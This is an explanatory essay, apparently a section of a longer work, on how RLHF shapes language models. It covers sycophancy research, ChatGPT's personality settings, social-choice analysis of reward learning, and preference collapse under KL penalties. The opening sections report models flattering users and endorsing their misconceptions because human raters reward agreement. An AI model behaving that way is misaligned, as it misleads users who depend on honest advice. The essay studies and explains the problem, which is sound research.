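Unlike the InstructGPT contractors, people who give a thumbs-up are usually rating an answer to their own question, soon after reading it. If the question rests on a mistake, the rater is the person who made it. Someone who shows ChatGPT a weak business plan may immediately give a thumbs-up to praise for it, and no rating will reflect the plan's failure a year later.

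Researchers had found a preference for agreement in human feedback well before the incident. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then used the labels to predict which response people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the chance of a response being chosen by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

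They then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the bias, because the corrections gave no explanation and the researchers had picked the best of 4,096 attempts at a persuasive response. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were judging somebody else's mistake.

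People also seem to like agreement when the views are their own. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses, in hypothetical cases and live conversations, and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because they will favour answers that share their misconceptions. Thumbs ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, but the conjecture remains untested.

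Later evidence suggests that the bias is smaller and less uniform than this might imply. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) used a language model to grade how much responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, people preferred the response that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

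The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large gap in Chatbot Arena is consistent with people rewarding agreement with their own mistakes. But the overall gap was larger in HH-RLHF, whose paid raters only played the part of users, so the comparison is inconclusive. It does suggest that who rates the answers, and what the developer asks them to judge, can change how strongly the data favour agreement.

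### From a slight bias to changed behaviour

How much a bias in the ratings matters depends on what optimisation does with it. Shapira and colleagues worked this out for a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the share of the reference policy's responses that endorse the belief. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over those responses, and m₀ the same average over responses that don't endorse it. (Their own β is the inverse of the one used here.) The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β), so its share of endorsements is

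p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Training therefore increases sycophancy on that prompt exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the reference policy endorses the belief 20% of the time and m₁ is three times m₀, the share rises to 43%. The same ratio has little absolute effect when the reference policy rarely endorses the belief, raising a share of 0.1% to only 0.3%.

When β is large and optimisation is weak, whether endorsements become more or less common depends only on which group has the higher average reward. As β falls, a few extreme scores can determine the outcome. Suppose every endorsement scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.7 and m₀ is 2.5, so endorsements become slightly more common. At β = 0.5, m₁ is 7.4 and m₀ is 221, and endorsements nearly disappear. Strong optimisation can also make flattery more common when corrections score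 higher on average, if a few flattering answers are very persuasive.

Even if most raters favour agreement, the learned reward may not be higher for it, because a few cases in which raters firmly reject flattery can outweigh many mild preferences for it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the average difference in reward between an endorsement and a correction equals the average log-odds that the endorsement wins. Suppose endorsements win 60% of the time in nine kinds of comparison out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

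To see how often real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistake by the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. Endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n increased, best-of-n sampling gave more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the others. The increase is somewhat expected, because they had selected those prompts for a reward that favours endorsement, though they measured it on responses from a different model. They also found that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised model it started from.

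The size of the bias varies widely between reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five open reward models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that the user had suggested. On school mathematics problems, the rate ranged from 25% to 87%, and from 25% to 76% even among the three models with 8 billion parameters. An attempt to remove the bias from inside the models helped in many cases but made one of those three worse on mathematics.

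Optimisation can also amplify a bias that nobody intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy. Their request did not mention agreement, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". They trained a 3-billion-parameter model against each rubric, and another against a rubric for the opposite value. The gap between the two groups' rates of inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after ten steps to 2.95 after a thousand, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. All 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The effect was modest, and most of the agreement occurred whichever rubric they used.

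Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. That training then increased some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' arguments. But when they used the same reward model for best-of-n sampling from a different starting model, two of the three forms they measured declined. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, and is not its only source.

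Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. A penalty of β·log(m₁/m₀) would return the rate of such endorsements to that of the reference policy while changing the rest of the trained policy as little as possible. They have not tested the penalty in training. It requires a reliable detector of these endorsements, and a policy trained against the detector could learn to exploit its errors.

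### What a choice of personality can fix

The April update had two separate faults. First, users' immediate approval was a poor measure of what even those users wanted from ChatGPT, if they wanted sound advice. Second, OpenAI gave everyone the same personality, a problem that a better measure would not have fixed. In its first account of the update, OpenAI conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities.

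OpenAI has since added settings for ChatGPT's personality. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported in December 2025 that users could turn warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headings and lists up or down. About a month earlier, OpenAI had added styles called Professional, Candid and Quirky. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* listed the default style, those three, and Friendly, Efficient and Cynical.

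These settings change how ChatGPT communicates, but not its abilities or safety rules. OpenAI gives the example of a user who is worried because someone read their message an hour ago and has not replied. ChatGPT offers the same reassurance in either tone, saying that an hour's silence is not unusual when set to Efficient and that life might have got busy when set to Friendly. A user who dislikes one tone can now choose the other. In posts collected by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some users complained that customising the model made it less intelligent, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

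Choosing a tone does not correct a reward that favours agreement. Users who suspect they need blunter criticism can pick Candid, but those most pleased by flattery have the least reason to change the setting. A blunter tone may not remove the flattery either, since a terse answer can still endorse a bad plan. OpenAI's remedy for that reward was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help when users eventually notice that the advice was bad, but it may help less when they come to trust the flattering model more, as participants in the 2025 experiments did.

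Personalities can also affect one another, because the same underlying model learns them all. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a personality called Nerdy. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favour answers that mentioned the creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some of the model's own answers were then used as examples in later supervised training, which reinforced the habit. A reward for warmth might spread from a Friendly setting in the same way, although OpenAI has reported no such case. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training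 before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same habit despite never having offered the personality.

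## One reward for people who disagree

A reward model's single score for each response, like OpenAI's single personality for every ChatGPT user, has to serve people who disagree. Standard training turns their conflicting choices into one ranking, which is not always the ranking that serves people best, even with unlimited comparisons and no errors in generalising from them.

### A narrow majority with little at stake

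Suppose 51% of users value response A at 0.6 and response B at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks their favourite, A wins 51% of the comparisons and its score is about 0.04 higher than B's. A policy optimised strongly enough will then give everyone A. But the average value of A is 0.51 × 0.6 = 0.306, while that of B is 0.51 × 0.5 + 0.49 × 1 = 0.745. The distortion is the best achievable average divided by the average users get, which is about 2.4 here.

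A better way of counting the same votes would not help, because the comparisons show which response each person prefers but not by how much. Suppose instead that the 51% value A at 1 and B at 0, while the 49% value A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. The votes are the same, but A now has the higher average value, 0.755 against 0.294.

Noisy choices restore some of this information, because people waver more when they care less. In the original example, if choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with κ = 10, the 51% pick A only 73% of the time, while the 49% pick B almost every time. A then wins 37% of all comparisons, so B gets the higher score. A scores higher only when κ exceeds about 39, so raters who choose more consistently can produce a worse result. Noise does not solve the problem completely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that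 two populations can have the same win rates but different average values unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with its advantage in value, which is not the case for the sigmoid curve.

### Reward learning as a Borda count

With more than two responses, a response's score depends on how it compares with all the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) showed that when raters differ in ways the reward model has no data on, standard reward learning ranks responses by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count goes up by one point each time a voter ranks a rival lower. In RLHF, the equivalent is how often raters prefer a response to a randomly drawn alternative.

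The proof is short if the win rates are known exactly and every response can have its own score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z. At the scores that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, a tiny change in r(y) makes no difference to the loss, which requires

average over z of sigmoid(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues found the same equation in the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

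Suppose we add a response C to the original example. C is a clumsier version of B, and everyone ranks it just below B. Raters compare all three pairs equally often and always pick the response they prefer. A wins 51% of its comparisons against each of the others. B wins 49% against A and all of its comparisons against C, for an average of 74.5%. The best-fitting scores now put B about 0.71 above A, which implies that 67% of people would choose B over A, when only 49% do. Adding C has reversed the order of A and B, even though nobody has changed their mind about either. The reversal happens to help the users in this example, since B has the higher average value.

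Near-copies like C are common in comparison data because language models word the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others, but it requires choosing how to measure similarity. They also note that many developers replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's verdict before training. Reward learning then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example, this ranks A first again.

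The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over responses that some love and others hate. Critics say it rewards blandness. Real reward models can also depart from the Borda count, because they score all responses with the same parameters and so can't adjust each score separately. For reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features, Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that training can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first.

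### How much average value can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how large distortion can get. They assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their own values and the same κ for everyone. A method receives the comparisons, a reference policy and a limit on the KL divergence from that policy. Its distortion is the highest average value any policy within the limit could deliver, divided by the average value the method's policy delivers as the number of comparisons grows without bound. They take the worst case over all populations, reference policies and KL limits. The analysis treats one prompt at a time, so it leaves out errors in generalising between prompts.

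If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) · (e^κ + 1)/(e^κ − 1).

This factor is about 1.08 for κ = 1, 2.53 for κ = 5 and 5.00 for κ = 10, and approaches κ/2 as κ grows. A person choosing between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 picks the better one 73% of the time with κ = 1 and 99.3% of the time with κ = 5. Most people can probably tell an excellent answer from a worthless one more than 73% of the time, so the larger values of κ seem more realistic.

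The factor comes from the bend in the sigmoid curve. A small difference in value, h, raises the chance of choosing the better response above one half by about κh/4. A difference of 1 raises it by sigmoid(κ) − 1/2, which is less than the κ/4 that a straight line would give. The factor is κ/4 divided by sigmoid(κ) − 1/2. Weak preferences therefore affect win rates more, relative to their size, than strong ones do.

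Gölz and colleagues proved the limit by using this to construct an example population. For κ = 5, suppose that about 20% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A's average value is then 0.20, about 2.5 times the others' 0.08. The 20% nearly always choose A, but the 80% choose against it about 62% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. The other responses also split evenly among themselves, so the comparisons give a method no way to find A among many responses.

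Several comparisons from each person could reveal that the people who choose A don't care about the rest. However, the limit still applies to any method that rarely gives a response that loses to every other by majority vote, such as RLHF without a KL constraint. A method that makes better use of repeated comparisons might escape the limit. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of tastes in the population. The time a person takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

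### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues showed to be possible. Developers train a model to predict which of two responses people prefer, instead of reducing preferences to a single score for each response. They then look for a policy whose responses people prefer to those of any other allowed policy at least half the time.

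This is the solution to a game between two policies. Each writes a response, and its payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can improve its payoff by changing its own behaviour. For example, suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Without a KL limit, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time, because a policy that always gave the same response would lose to another policy. In practice, developers approximate the equilibrium by training a policy against versions of itself.

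The guarantee follows from an inequality about a single person. If that person values one response at u and another at v, the probability that they choose the response worth u exceeds one half by at most

(κ/4)·u − s·v, where s = sigmoid(κ) − 1/2.

People prefer the Nash policy at least half the time to any allowed policy, including the policy with the highest average value. Averaging the inequality over people and responses therefore gives

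0 ≤ (κ/4)·(average value of the Nash policy) − s·(highest average value).

The distortion is therefore at most (κ/4)/s, the factor above. This result holds for every reference policy, every KL limit, and every way of choosing pairs that gives each pair some chance of appearing. It requires people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The guarantee for RLHF is weaker, and DPO has the same distortion in this analysis. Without a KL limit, RLHF gives everyone the response with the highest Borda count. Its distortion is then at most the square of the optimal factor, or 1.17 for κ = 1, 6.42 for κ = 5 and 25.0 for κ = 10. For large κ, the worst case is at least about κ, twice that of Nash learning. The upper bound holds only if developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. Otherwise, the distortion can be unlimited. Gölz and colleagues note that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard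 fits the same formula to its users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. The model at the top could therefore be much less useful on average than another on the list.

Nash learning has a better worst case than RLHF, but RLHF does better for some populations. In the example with A, B and C, 51% of people prefer A to each of the others, so Nash learning always gives A, with an average value of 0.306. RLHF gives B, with an average value of 0.745. The guarantee doesn't cover that example, because people there always pick their favourite. With κ = 50, the guarantee applies and allows a distortion of up to 25, but the result is the same if everyone values C at 0.05 less than B.

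### Where the comparisons come from

Gölz and colleagues proved that a KL limit can make the distortion of RLHF grow exponentially with κ, even when developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose that κ = 10 and that 9,998 people out of 10,000 value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other two value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Suppose also that almost every comparison includes C. B beats C in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000 and A beats C in only about 2.2, because the two people who value B always choose it. B therefore gets a higher score than A.

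This matters when the policy cannot give C, which has the highest score. Suppose the reference policy almost never writes C, and writes A and B about equally often. A KL limit of log 2 then keeps C very rare but allows any mix of A and B. RLHF trains the policy to write B, which has an average value of 0.0002, when A would have given 0.1, so the distortion is about 500.

The example works only because the comparisons are full of a response that the reference policy hardly ever writes. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue that this mismatch, not RLHF itself, causes the exponential loss. The paper shares an author, Haghtalab, with the earlier one, and its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores before the policy trains on them. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees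 for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) set out the conditions for the most favourable result in that analysis. If κ is at least 1 and both responses in each comparison come independently from the reference policy, the distortion grows at most in proportion to κ. The optimal factor grows at the same rate, although RLHF may have a larger constant.

Oko and colleagues find that, in a representative case with a mismatch, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to κ·B. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the reference policy. Because of the logarithm, B is only 6.9 for a ratio of 1,000 and 13.8 for a ratio of one million. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme".

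The risk therefore depends on how developers collect their comparisons. If raters compare responses from the same model that is later used as the reference, the two distributions should be close. They may be far apart if the compared responses come from other models. Fresh comparisons are one remedy for over-optimisation, but they could also increase the mismatch if they come from later policies while training restarts from the original supervised model, as in the best setups that Wolf and colleagues tested.

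### Protecting the worst-off group

A policy can have no distortion and still neglect some people. If 90% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 10% value them the other way round, always giving A maximises the average value, but the 10% get nothing. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when groups differ in their preferences, a policy trained on a single reward must fall short of what is best for some group. The minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences diverge from everyone else's and as its share of the data shrinks.

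How well a single reward fits each group depends on the group's share of the raters. Suppose the reward gap between A and B is 1 for one group and −1 for another, with κ = 1. If the groups are equally large, the best-fitting single gap is 0, which is wrong by 1 for both. If 90% of raters belong to the group that prefers A, the fitted gap is 0.78, which is wrong by 0.22 for them and by 1.78 for the other 10%.

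Chakraborty and colleagues propose sorting raters into groups by their choices, fitting a separate reward model for each group, and training one policy to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off. In the original example, 51% of raters value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, and the rest value A at 0 and B at 1. The best policy by this standard gives A about 45% of the time, so both groups receive about 0.545. If the policy always gave B, the majority would receive 0.5 and the minority 1. Compared with that, the best policy for the worst-off group raises the majority's reward by 0.045 but lowers the minority's by 0.455, and the average falls from 0.745 to 0.545.

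Whether that is fair is a moral question, but the method also has a technical difficulty. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score in one group's reward model would not change how well it fits the data, but could change which group counts as worst off. Developers therefore have to choose a common scale for the groups on some other basis.

A less drastic approach is to maximise the average value while limiting how badly any person or group can do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) derives methods of this kind for people whose values are linear in a set of known features. Protecting the worst-off person as far as possible is a special case. In the example, guaranteeing each group at least 0.52 would mean giving A 20% of the time, for an average value of 0.657.

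### Groupwise learning from human feedback

All of these methods give everyone the same policy, so they must trade one group's interests against another's. An assistant with user accounts often has information about each user from their settings, custom instructions or earlier conversations. Brodkey and colleagues use such information in groupwise learning from human feedback, which extends Nash learning to policies that treat members of different groups differently.

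Developers name the groups before training, and the system must be able to identify each user's groups. If the groups did not overlap, Nash learning could run separately in each one. But a user may be a parent, a novice and over 60, and can still receive only one response. Ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, so treating each combination as a separate group would leave many with hardly any data.

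Groupwise learning instead keeps one set of response probabilities, called a specialist, for each group. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the specialists for all of that user's groups and asks the user to compare two responses. It then adjusts those specialists to favour the response the user preferred, and gives more weight to any that seem to do better than the current mixture. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds of training, and new users don't need to compare any responses.

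After enough comparisons, members of each group will on average like the policy's responses at least about as much as those of any single allowed policy. The proof for Nash learning then applies within each group and gives the same optimal factor, measured against the best policy for that group. This guarantee is stronger than that of maximising the reward of the worst-off group, which can leave the other groups with far less reward than they could have had. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but also rises as the smallest group's share of users falls. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

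Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They treated the ratings as the true values and simulated one comparison per person, in which the person always picked the coffee they had rated higher. They evaluated six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The reference policy served all four coffees equally often, and the KL limit capped any one coffee at about 73% of servings. They trained on nine-tenths of the people and measured the distortion on the rest, repeating this with different splits.

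The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08 with groupwise learning and 1.28 with Nash learning. It was 1.25 when the groupwise algorithm treated the whole population as a single group, so most of the improvement came from using the groups. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, better than either method that learned one policy for everybody. Those two methods raised the average value across the population but left several groups worse off.

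Groupwise learning kept its advantage when the researchers made the simulated choices noisy. With κ = 4, the worst-group distortion was 1.09 for groupwise learning and 1.27 for Nash learning. But with much noisier choices, at κ = 0.5 and 1, a version that compared random pairs did slightly worse than serving the coffees at random. In another test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. The worst-group distortion was 1.07 for groupwise learning and 1.36 for Nash learning, though the ratings only simulated how such people would judge.

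In both tests, the algorithm chose from a short fixed list. Neither trained a language model to write responses, so they avoided the difficulty of generalising to new text. The researchers also used their judgment to choose the coffee groups, after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, and they had seen the data before. A developer who knows less about which differences matter might choose less useful groups. People whose tastes differ in a way nobody named in advance have only the guarantees for the broader groups they belong to. An assistant with no information about a new user can offer only the response probabilities it learned for everyone.

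## How a majority preference becomes near certainty

Suppose 80% of the people asked prefer response A to response B, and a reward model's scores predict exactly that split. The optimisation step may still produce a policy that gives A so often that users almost never see B. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where the policy gives almost all probability to the majority's choice although a substantial minority disagrees.

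### From 80/20 to a million to one

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how far the split shifts. Let p be the share of people who prefer y to the only alternative, y′. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)) equals p, which means that

r(y) − r(y′) = log(p/(1 − p)).

Putting this gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives the ratio of the two probabilities:

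π*(y)/π*(y′) = (π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

So π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·p^(1/β), and π*(y′) to π_ref(y′)·(1 − p)^(1/β). DPO has the same optimum, so the result applies to it too.

If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the optimal policy at β = 1 reproduces people's 80/20 split. At β = 0.1, odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the policy gives A 99.9999% of the time. According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal policy gives the majority's choice, again with an even reference.

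| People's split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The shift is so large because, when β is small, the penalty is much smaller than the gain in reward. Moving from an even split to always giving A raises the expected reward by half of log 4, or 0.69, and moves the policy log 2, or 0.69 nats, away from the reference. At β = 1 the gain and the penalty cancel, so a partial shift scores better than always giving A. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only a tenth of the gain.

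The result extends to more than two responses if people's choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, which generalises Bradley-Terry to choices among several options. Then p is the share of people who prefer a response to all the others. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference policy gives all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time.

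These figures describe the exact optimum, which real training may not reach. Developers often stop early, which preserves some of the minority's share. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because more training still moves the policy towards the same target. The figures also assume that the score gaps are the right size. An overfitted reward model tends to exaggerate these gaps. Correcting for that would require a β above 1, but the usual values are far below 1.

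### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty reduces variety further. Raheja and Pochhi cite the theorem that, with no penalty, the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. A majority of 51% would then be enough to eliminate the other answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts. This seems the better explanation. The paper proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the policy's probability of producing it, so that the policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward. Bradley-Terry scores, which can be negative, would first need converting into positive numbers.

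*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference policy can give keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee still allows a probability of 0.0001%, so it has no practical benefit for a user who wants response B.

Slocum and colleagues object that raising β makes the policy less extreme but also ties it more closely to the reference policy, which has biases of its own.

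### The pull of the reference policy

Suppose 40% of people prefer A and 60% prefer B, but the reference policy gives A 90% of the time. At β = 1, the optimal policy weights A by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and B by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so it gives A about 86% of the time, although most people prefer B. Xiao and colleagues derived this bias and showed that it remains when developers replace the KL divergence with other standard measures of the distance between two distributions.

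Lowering β weakens the reference's influence but amplifies the majority preference. At β = 0.1, the policy in this example gives A only 13.5% of the time, although 40% of people prefer it. A β of about 0.16 would reproduce the 40/60 split here. But if the reference gives both answers equally often, only β = 1 reproduces the split, so no single β matches people's preferences on every prompt.

Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, to see how uneven real reference policies are. In many pairs, the reference policy gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so generally shrinks exponentially with length.

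That comparison may overstate the bias against opinions. Any exact wording of a long answer is improbable, but thousands of other wordings can express the same view. A policy could therefore express two views about equally often, even if it rarely produced any particular text expressing either one.

### The cost of training on one weighting of criteria

A concentrated policy also causes trouble when one person's priorities change from task to task. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), each response has a score on each of several criteria, and a set of weights combines the scores into one reward. The developer trains the policy with one set of weights, but users may need another.

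Suppose response A scores 0.9 for detail and 0.2 for ease of reading, while B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 on detail and 0.3 on ease, A's reward is 0.69 and B's is 0.55. With the weights reversed, A's reward is 0.41 and B's is 0.75. If we start from a reference policy that gives A and B equally often and train on the first weights, the trained policy gives A 80% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, it gives B only about once in 1.2 million responses. A user with the reversed weights then gets an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.58 from the reference policy and 0.75 from a policy that always gives B.

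Gans proves that whenever two weightings have different best responses, a sufficiently concentrated policy trained on one is strictly worse under the other than a system that learns the user's weights and then selects the best response. This inequality is a weak result, because any policy that sometimes gives an inferior response does worse than a perfect selector. The limit as β approaches zero is more informative, because the shortfall under the training weights disappears while the shortfall under the other weights approaches a fixed amount, 0.34 in this example.

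Selecting afterwards works only if the policy still produces the response the user needs. A selector could find B in a couple of attempts from the even reference, but would need about a million from the policy trained at β = 0.01. The selector must also use the current user's weights. Shapira and colleagues treat best-of-n sampling with a fixed reward as another way of shifting the policy towards high scores. If two responses are equally frequent and n = 20, the lower-scoring one wins only if all 20 samples are that response, which happens about one time in a million. This probability is the same whether the people whose preferences shaped the reward split 80/20 or 51/49.

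Generating and scoring several responses also takes time and computing power. Gans concludes that building the preference into training can be better when developers cannot spare them. If the reward is accurate and everyone will always use the same weights, training improves on unselected responses from the original model at any β. If the weights may change and selection is impractical, he recommends a larger β.

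### Matching the reward model's probabilities

Xiao and colleagues looked for a training objective whose optimum reproduces the split recorded by the reward model. Their answer, preference-matching RLHF, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, H(π), the average of −log π(y) over the policy's own responses. Entropy is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The objective becomes

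maximise: expected r(y) + H(π).

This is equivalent to the standard objective with β = 1 and a reference policy that makes every response equally likely. The optimal policy therefore gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If their scores differ by log 4, the two responses get probabilities of 80% and 20%. Xiao and colleagues also proved that this is essentially the only bonus or penalty of its kind with this property, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum.

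Most possible sequences of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model never learned to score them. Without a reference policy to exclude them, the entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them too. Training OPT-1.3B this way produced a perplexity of about 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a model's text is, token by token, and very high values usually indicate poor text. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48, but one of its answers was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

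A conditional version therefore applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. Xiao and colleagues measured the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of responses, where zero is a perfect match. In the best-reported comparisons, it fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In the Llama comparison, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the output was less varied by that measure despite the entropy bonus. The researchers suggest that the policy had concentrated on the responses above the threshold.

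### Separate weights for variety and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference policy but give its two jobs separate weights. The negative of the KL divergence is the sum of two parts:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + average of log π_ref(y).

The first part rewards variety, and the second rewards responses that the reference policy finds likely. Standard RLHF multiplies both by β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, multiplies the first by α and the second by β. For two responses, the optimal policy is proportional to

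π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α).

When α equals β, this is the standard result. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, an even reference leaves an 80/20 preference split unchanged. The 90/10 reference with 40/60 preferences gives about 45/55 instead of 86/14. With α = 1 and β = 0, the method becomes preference-matching RLHF.

Developers can already get more varied text more simply by raising the sampling temperature. For each token it generates, a model at temperature t raises the probability of every possible next token to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 1. Soft Preference Learning in effect applies a temperature of α/β to whole responses, which keeps them in the same order of probability.

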